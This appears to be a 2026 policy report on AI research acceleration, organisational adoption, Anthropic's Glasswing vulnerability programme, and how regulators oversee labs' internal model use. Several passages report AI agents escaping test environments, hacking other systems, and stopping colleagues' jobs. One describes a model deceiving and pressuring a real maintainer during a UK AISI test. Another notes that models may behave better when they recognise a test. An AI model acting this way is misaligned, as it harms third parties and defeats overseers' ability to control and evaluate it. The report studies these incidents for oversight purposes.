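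Claims about research speed can seem easier to check than they are because they are numerical. Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer, a fourfold gain in output by its staff's own estimate, and an overall research speedup of less than twofold. These figures measure different things, so they needn't conflict. Outsiders can repeat an experiment like METR's comparison of people working with an older and a newer model, at least once both models are public. To check the overall speedup, they would need the lab's records and an estimate of how fast the lab would have progressed without AI, which two experts with the same records could reasonably disagree about.

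Labs could make some safety claims easier to check by stating them more narrowly. Suppose a lab claims that its monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts by its agents. Outsiders could plant a few hundred attempts without telling the monitoring team which ones they were, then count how many the monitoring caught. This would take much less work than building the monitoring system, but it would test the claim only for the kinds of sabotage the outsiders had thought to plant.

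## Complementary investment: what it takes to use a capability

An organisation can confirm that a model does what its maker claims, and even understand why, but still get little work out of it. Someone has to choose tasks for the model, give it the right data, check its output and change procedures that assumed a person would do the work. Complementary investment is spending on the skills, data, procedures and reorganisation that a new technology needs to be of much use.

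These changes can take much longer than a release lag. If a company needs two years to reorganise its work around Claude Fable 5, getting a model of that class 105 days earlier, when Anthropic's staff did, would have cut the total delay by only about an eighth.

### Electric motors in American factories

In the late 1980s, economists could not explain why computers had spread so widely without visibly improving productivity. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had been just as slow. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity driving machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

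In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so productivity barely rose. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But a new layout often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

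Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of these motors. His estimate rests on a statistical association in one country, and AI doesn't require new buildings, so the forty-year delay is a poor forecast for AI. But the reason for the delay may still apply, because a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing much the same as the factory owner who kept the shafts.

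### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make an organisation look worse before it looks better. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) traces this to how statisticians measure productivity, which is output divided by inputs such as labour and equipment. When a firm moves staff from serving customers to redesigning procedures, measured productivity falls because the national accounts mostly leave the value of the new procedures out of the firm's output. Later the procedures raise output, and because the accounts don't count them as an input either, measured productivity rises by more than it should. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J. After adjusting for such unmeasured assets, mostly connected with software and computers, the paper estimates that American productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

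Suppose an agency has 100 staff and produces 100 units of work a year. It moves 10 of them to retraining and writing new procedures for two years, so output falls to 90. In the third year, the retraining and new procedures raise output to 120.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Total gain or loss so far | 0 | −10 | −20 | 0 | +20 |

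At the end of the first year, a budget reviewer sees an agency with the same staff and budget doing 10% less work. If the reviewer cancels the project, the 10 people return to their old jobs and output recovers to 100. The cancellation then looks like a good decision, because nobody sees that output would have reached 120 if the project had continued.

The reviewer can't tell from first-year output whether the project will succeed, because a project that was going to fail would also produce 90 units that year. A small trial could help. If one team of ten adopted the new procedures early and its output rose from 10 units to 12, the agency would have evidence for continuing before the whole change was complete.

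Fast progress in AI makes the calculation harder. If a new model makes the procedures obsolete after a single year of use, the agency recovers only the 20 units it lost. Investing in skills that carry over from one model to the next is safer. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher whose company sells AI training to businesses, goes further and argues that an organisation's ability to build skills is the only asset that survives each generation of models.

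### How OpenAI uses its own agents

AI labs make many of these investments first, partly because they start earlier and partly because they are well suited to making them. Their staff can write their own tools, much of their work already exists as code and logs that an agent can read, and they can often tell quickly when an experiment has failed.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain all the improvement. Knowing what to delegate is a complementary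 skill, which OpenAI's researchers had months to practise.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. Agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. To keep that many agents usefully busy, a researcher has to divide a project into separate pieces and keep track of them all, which is closer to managing a team than to using software.

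The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

OpenAI's habits and procedures changed too. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI wrote in September that attendance had fallen during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and that one team had stopped holding the sessions. But in the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

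Even a lab loses output when it makes such changes. After agents compromised its research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows around tighter security. OpenAI could decide for itself to accept this loss, but the agency in the example would have had to defend it to a budget reviewer.

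### What an agency or an ordinary firm would need

Matching OpenAI's use, at $2,400 per person per day, would cost $600,000 per person over 250 working days, or $60 million a year for 100 staff. Few agencies could justify that for everyone, though some could afford it for a small team.

Checking the agents' work is a larger difficulty. Suppose an agency gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and 46 succeed. If staff have to redo the other 54 from scratch, the agents save 46 × 3 = 138 hours before checking. But staff don't know in advance which 46 are right, so they have to check all 100. Compared with not using AI, the agency saves 88 hours if each check takes half an hour, but loses 12 hours if each takes an hour and a half.

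The break-even point is 83 minutes of checking per task. At March's success rate of 23%, it would have been 41 minutes. As models improve, AI becomes worthwhile for organisations that check more slowly, so those that check quickly benefit first. A programmer can often run a test in seconds, while an official who asks an agent to summarise a company's safety case may have to read most of the case to know whether the summary is fair. An agency's success rate might also start well below 46%, because its staff have less practice choosing tasks and its tools are less suited to those tasks.

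Labs can miss errors in checking too. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated mathematics on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

Agents also need access to data. O'Reilly's company found that tools built by staff in one department often failed elsewhere because other departments couldn't see the same data. DJ Patil, who built the systems at the American health insurer Devoted Health, says the company could start using AI immediately because it had already spent years putting its data in order.

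Staff need to know what they may do with that data. The security firm Trail of Bits has a handbook that specifies which AI tools employees may use on clients' code and explains why. A regulator would need similar rules before letting AI agents read the trade secrets that companies have given it.

Employees may have good reasons not to share what they learn. Someone who works out how to automate half of their own job could look replaceable if they told a manager. O'Reilly cites the business professor Ethan Mollick's observation that people hide their use of AI for this reason, and argues that companies have to reward those who share. Public agencies have less freedom to offer bonuses, but they may find it easier to promise job security.

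### Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for software flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, is a useful test of what early access achieves by itself. About 50 partners joined at first, and within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic concluded that progress in software security had been limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and was now limited by how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

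Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Each project's maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's published counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
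|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The proportion of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over this period, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100 flaws a month. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

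Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of fixes. In Anthropic's public ledger, he counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 reported to maintainers but not yet fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Between early September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The 217 is probably too low, because Garrity's own search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

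Neither count covers what partners did with their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. Cornelißen thinks some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and some is based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix such flaws already had too much to do. Five months later, the 90-day period could no longer explain why early reports remained unpatched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, more than 900 reports from that period would still have had no known patch, though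 some may have been duplicates or mistakes.

The shortage of people is better documented. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check findings before it reported them, but by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It also lacked the staff to report some flaws it had confirmed. In a survey by the software vendor Echo, cited in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 37% of more than 80 American security leaders said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on finding more flaws.

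Sending unchecked reports leaves maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 45 reports by early November. The project rejected 19 of the 34 it examined, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers did not intend to fix, and one well-studied project may not be typical. But if most reports were like curl's, maintainers would spend much of their time investigating flaws that did not exist.

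It is also unclear how much the restricted model contributed to finding flaws. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests a large advantage, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

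Outsiders would need more data to settle this. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The Atlantic Council noted that two months after the announcement, the public could see the details of only 27 of the ledger's 1,611 entries. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, since attackers could exploit a flaw published before it is patched. Slow patching therefore also delays what outsiders can learn about the model.

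Companies that controlled their own software did much better than volunteers. Mozilla could find a flaw, write the patch and ship it in the next version. Anthropic sold its business customers a tool that used a public model, Opus 4.7, to find flaws and suggest fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had found with a stronger model and reported to them. Anthropic's explanation was that the customers were repairing their own code. The customers also had paid programmers and the authority to make changes, though their flaws may have been easier to fix.

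### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and institutions can only change slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. For example, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of all working hours.

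In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries. He thinks the economic lead goes to the country that spreads a general technology most widely through ordinary work, which depends on training large numbers of people to use it. In a passage that O'Reilly quotes, Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter". The usual theory is that the lead goes to the country that dominates a new industry, but Japan led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s and did not overtake the United States.

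Others reply that AI can do much of the adapting itself. An AI agent can write documentation, reorganise data and answer new users' questions, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that AI systems with the full abilities of a human employee would spread very quickly, because they could read a company's files in minutes. On this view, adoption is slow mainly because the models still lack important abilities. If Patel is right, outsiders could catch up much faster once the models improve, without decades of training.

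Some evidence from 2026 supports the faster view. OpenAI's agents took over technical support that colleagues used to provide, and business customers patched thousands of flaws within weeks of getting a new tool. Programmers have also changed their habits quickly. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. It received 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures that Catrinescu collected. The decline began before language models existed, but it accelerated after ChatGPT appeared.

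The evidence favours the sceptics more when work is harder to specify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an evaluation published on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, AI as Normal Technology, found that such research remained difficult for frontier agents. The researchers called the findings tentative because the sample was small. They also acknowledged that their known views could have influenced the work, and recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Reorganising an agency is also open-ended, since nobody can fully describe the finished result to an AI agent.

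Employment data show that companies are already changing whom they hire. In June 2026, the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 working in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. But the OECD thinks language models have played only a limited role in young people's difficulties in the job market, and the European Central Bank mainly blames a cooling economy for those in the euro area. The employment figures also don't measure productivity, and a company can hire fewer juniors without producing more.

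Weak productivity statistics wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the J-curve predicts them while organisations are still investing. This makes the theory too easy to defend, since someone can always say the gains haven't arrived yet. A better test would compare organisations that use the same models. If those that had retrained staff and rewritten procedures improved more than those that had only bought subscriptions, complementary investment would be the likely reason. If both groups improved equally, the agents, rather than the organisations, would seem to be adapting.

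Glasswing suggests the answer will differ between institutions. Agents can reduce the work of writing a patch or a new procedure, but a maintainer still has to accept the patch, and an agency may need lawyers, unions or legislators to agree before it can use the procedure. A software company can often make such changes within weeks. Many companies may therefore adapt to AI much sooner than their regulators can.

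## What governments are told and what they can do with it

A regulator with trained staff and good procedures still needs to find out what the labs are doing. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover internal deployment, and six American companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. The state laws give officials summaries and incident reports, but no power to test the systems. The European Commission has been able to run its own tests since August 2026.

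### What labs must report about internal use

The three state laws share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. The company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

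Each law also requires the company to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires one every three months unless the company specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a different schedule only if a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) similarly allows one only if the state's emergency management agency agrees.

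The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. California's bill would originally have made internal-use assessments public, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Companies also have to summarise only the assessments they have made. A company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, though it would still have to follow the process in its published framework.

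Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The laws list four kinds of incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

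Many of the incidents Anthropic recorded during internal use of Mythos Preview would probably not qualify. For example, when one version stopped other researchers' jobs, nobody was hurt, and it isn't clear that the model deceived anyone. Casar's question about how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their containers would also go unanswered, because a model can leave a container without injuring or deceiving anyone.

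Europe's AI Act works alongside a code of practice that labs can sign. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use. Among general-purpose models, it mentions only those that a company places on the market. But an explanatory passage treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. Kwon and Casper think the act covers most internal models, because labs usually connect them to tools and company computers.

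Labs report to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the code, a lab must give the office a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the office mainly gets a high-level description of the lab's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents. But they also take the view that internal integration counts as placing a model on the market, which would seem to require the detailed report as well. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a lab can argue that only the lighter duty applies.

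The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

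On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so the auditors will start work before they have common standards to audit against. Because the accord isn't binding, the government can't use it to demand the auditors' findings.

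| | Information about internal use | Recipient | Timing | Can the recipient inspect or test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | General safety framework, serious incidents | EU AI Office | New assessment after material changes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months or the company's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | No |
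| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months unless the office agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | As in New York; audits yearly from 2028 | No, but a private auditor can inspect records |
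| White House Accord | Voluntary audits and board reviews | No binding duty to report | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No |

### When internal use counts

Kwon and Casper examined these rules in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the White House Accord. They found gaps in what the rules cover, how the rules deal with systems that keep changing, and how regulators learn what exists.

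California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so use by its own staff doesn't require one. Anthropic would have had to publish a report on Mythos Preview only when the first partners got access, six weeks after its staff did. It would not need to publish one for Model 2 unless it released the model.

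Both laws also require a company to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A lab could measure this by how many staff use the model, how much computing power it uses or how much the lab relies on its results. For Mythos Preview, the day the lab opened the model to all staff would be a sensible dividing line. Many models may have no such day, because use can grow from a few experiments into routine work without a formal decision.

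Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide when extra duties apply. A regulator could look at what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk well, but officials would depend on the company's description of the system. Or a law could apply the duties once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a threshold. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model used heavily and miss a dangerous one used rarely.

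Later legislation has not closed this gap. Illinois copied the phrase "extensively internally" without defining it. A federal bill published in July, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), also defines deployment as giving access to a third party. New York could address the gap without new legislation, because its office can write rules to implement the act.

The EU AI Act's coverage of testing inside labs is already in dispute. In October, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption exempts such testing. The act exempts research and testing before a system enters service, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the second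 exemption shouldn't cover AI that a company uses to speed up commercial development. But a company could still claim the first by describing an escape as part of a test before deployment.

### Reports on systems that keep changing

A quarterly summary can miss a short release lag. If a company reports every three months and starts using a model on a random day, there is a 46% chance that a reporting date falls within the next 42 days, the release lag for Mythos Preview's first partners. The summary may also be out of date when it arrives, because time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reports.

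Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and puts to new uses every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but each change may have looked too small to report. The American laws let the company decide which changes are substantial. The European code lists specific triggers, such as access to more tools or computing power, and requires a new assessment if the provider has reasonable grounds to think its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". This comes closer to tracking how the system changes, but the provider still makes the judgement.

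Illinois' annual audit could help here, even though it happens once a year rather than once a quarter. An auditor can review the year's records, list every retraining and new permission, and check whether the company applied its own rules each time. This might catch a series of small changes that added up to a large one. The audit would usually come too late to affect the decision to use the system, but a company that expects it has a reason to keep better records.

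### Relying on the company's account

Even when a report arrives on time, officials have only the company's own account. California and New York ask for summaries, not the test results, methods or incident logs behind them. Both states' laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. To enforce that rule, an official first has to notice a false or misleading statement. When Anthropic's public and private statements about research speed differed in August, METR could compare them because it had read both. A state office that received only a summary could not have made that comparison.

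New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper consider this an improvement on California, where officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. But the register lists companies and their contacts, not their internal models, so a regulator might know about Anthropic without knowing that it has a Model 2.

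Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent checks. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor can't have financial ties to the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. It may see all the unredacted material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read documents on site and forbid notes or copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and assess the developer's internal controls.

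The state sees less than the auditor. The company sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general a redacted report, and although both can request access, that access is also subject to redactions. The audit covers compliance with the law, which largely means whether the company followed the framework it wrote. If that framework had a weak test for dangerous abilities, the company could run the test as written and still pass the audit.

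New York considered stronger checks and dropped them. The original bill required third-party audits and let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety plan (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The final version, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), contains neither provision. Companies must keep the unredacted plan for five years but don't have to hand it over. A bill introduced in May would add outside verification, and the bill-tracking site Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to committee.

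The largest change since January is in Europe. On August 2 the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Such powers go well beyond reading summaries, but the Commission's questions followed incidents that the companies had disclosed. This supports Kwon and Casper's point that a regulator can use its powers only if it knows where to look.

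Restricting market access also has little direct effect on a model that a lab never meant to sell, so fines matter more for internal deployment. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and New York's maximum fines are the same. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading labs.

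Employees may be the best remaining source of information. California and Illinois protect staff who report certain violations, and large developers there must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and accept some risk to their careers, so they are more likely to reveal a serious breach than a gradual change in how a lab uses its models.

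### What the testing bodies have to work with

Government testing bodies avoid some of these problems because they examine models directly. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office have very different resources and powers, and they don't publish comparable figures.

UK AISI is well funded for a public body. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a senior researcher can earn at a leading lab. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has relied on voluntary agreements with the labs, so the labs can limit what it sees.

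CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI plan, Axios reported. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's budget was about $86 million, more than five times CAISI's. If CAISI spent its whole budget, including the money for salaries, on AI at list prices, it could give 25 people the median OpenAI researcher's October usage every month for a year.

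Recruitment is difficult too, though a larger budget would help with pay. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government, and that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That total isn't comparable with UK AISI's because it includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. The office also put out a tender in 2025, worth about €9 million, for outside technical assistance on AI safety. It has stronger legal powers than either of the other bodies, but the Commission has had them only since August, and the office has less experience testing frontier models than UK AISI.

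Unlike CAISI, the new state offices don't have to depend entirely on legislators for money each year, because New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. The charges could pay for specialists to read risk summaries. It is less clear that they could pay for the offices' own experiments, since neither law gives officials a model to test.

### The American reviews of summer 2026

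In 2026, the US government got access to models before their release, largely through negotiation. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 setting up a framework to vet the security risks of the most advanced systems. The government can take up to a month to vet a system before its public release, and participation is voluntary, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. An earlier draft would have given it 90 days (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)).

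Even a full month of access before release comes late if the concern is internal use. A government review that started 30 days before Fable 5's release would have begun 75 days after Anthropic's staff first used a model of that class. If a lab only uses a model internally, there is no release date to trigger a review, so the review would never happen.

The first reviews began before the agencies had agreed what to look for. Amazon reported a problem with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and the government eventually imposed export controls on Anthropic. Officials and companies had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify that response. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a standard for rating severity might have prevented the controls. Companies also faced licensing requirements.

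OpenAI then negotiated with the government before the wide release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" and said the company would learn from going through it for the first time. The government had reportedly approved the release, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Customers therefore could not tell whether officials had found the model safe, found problems they considered tolerable, or run out of time.

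That last possibility is a weakness of any review with a deadline. Suppose an agency has one team, which needs three weeks to test a model, and two labs submit models on the same day. The team finishes the second model after six weeks, 12 days past a 30-day limit. If labs may release at the deadline, the second lab can release its model before the review is finished. Extra documents would not help, because the team would have more to read in the same 30 days.

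The FDA also has 30 days to review a company's application to start a clinical trial of a new drug. The trial may then begin unless the agency has serious concerns and puts it on hold. The FDA can use the time well because it has experienced reviewers. The June order gave AI officials a similar period but left participation voluntary. Export controls gave the government leverage over Anthropic, but they are a crude way to respond to a flaw in a model's safeguards.

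Outsiders had trouble judging the process because the government kept the framework confidential. On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the president to publish it. Publishing who conducts a review, what access they have and what happens if they don't finish would carry much less risk than publishing test questions, which could help labs prepare models to pass the tests.

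### What UK AISI learned from its own failed test

UK AISI's investigation of an incident in July 2026 shows what a public body can find out if it has a model, records and the ability to repeat an experiment. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model went beyond the test and acted against a real software project, using deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

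*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute recreated the scenario and ran it again with changes. One natural explanation for the attack was that the model thought its target was part of the exercise, so in some runs the investigators told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This should have made attacks less common if a misunderstanding had caused the original one, but the rate did not fall. The model might not have believed them, so the result doesn't completely rule out a misunderstanding.

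The investigators also asked the model separately about the same kind of attack, and it often said that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who only interviewed the model could have concluded that it would behave well. A risk summary under the state laws could likewise report such answers truthfully and still mislead officials about how the model acts.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate therefore doesn't show that they have become safer, since they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a scenario that the models couldn't distinguish from real work, or some way to examine the models' internal processing.

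None of this required legal powers, only unusual access. The institute needed a version of the model with safeguards off to measure its full abilities, but this made a failure more dangerous. The institute also left the internet connected, relying on the model to stay within the exercise, and the model went outside it. OpenAI had a similar failure the same month, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A public testing body needs to be good at containing models as well as measuring them, and a government that demands access to more dangerous systems takes on part of the risk.

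The institute published its findings about three months after the test. That is reasonable for a careful investigation, but it is three times as long as the longest review the American order allows. A regulator working to the order's schedule would have had to decide about the model before it knew why the incident happened.

### Whether governments need more information or more capacity

Disclosure and capacity multiply each other, but in a particular case one of them usually runs short first.

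California's Office of Emergency Services could hire 50 machine-learning researchers and still know little more about an unreleased model than what its developer put in a summary. The cryptographers who disagreed in December about which algorithms were unsafe had a similar problem. In both cases, the remedy would be access to better evidence.

The American reviews had more trouble with capacity. Companies were negotiating with the government and giving it early access, but officials had no agreed scale for judging jailbreaks. The agency with the relevant technical staff had less than a fifth of the money outside experts thought it needed. Longer reports from the labs would have added to officials' work, while more testers and an agreed standard would have made the existing access more useful.

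The European Commission's main problem may have shifted in August from getting information to having enough skilled staff. Before then, it mostly had to accept what providers sent it. It can now evaluate models itself, but the number of evaluations will depend partly on how many people it has who can run them. It will still need information first for internal models that nobody outside the labs has heard of.

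An agency can tell from its backlog whether it needs more staff or stronger powers. It needs staff if reports go unread because nobody has time, and stronger powers if its analysts have read everything and still have specific questions that no company has to answer. New York's office can address both needs, because it can charge the labs for its costs and write rules that require further reports. The law it administers takes effect on January 1, 2027.

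## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work in their offices, although no law required them to. An embedded evaluator can read internal records, question staff and follow a model through training, so it learns far more than a state office can from a quarterly summary. But it needs the company's permission to be there, and the company can remove information from its reports.

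### Why testing a finished model isn't enough

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, after training had ended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing at that stage misses serious risks.

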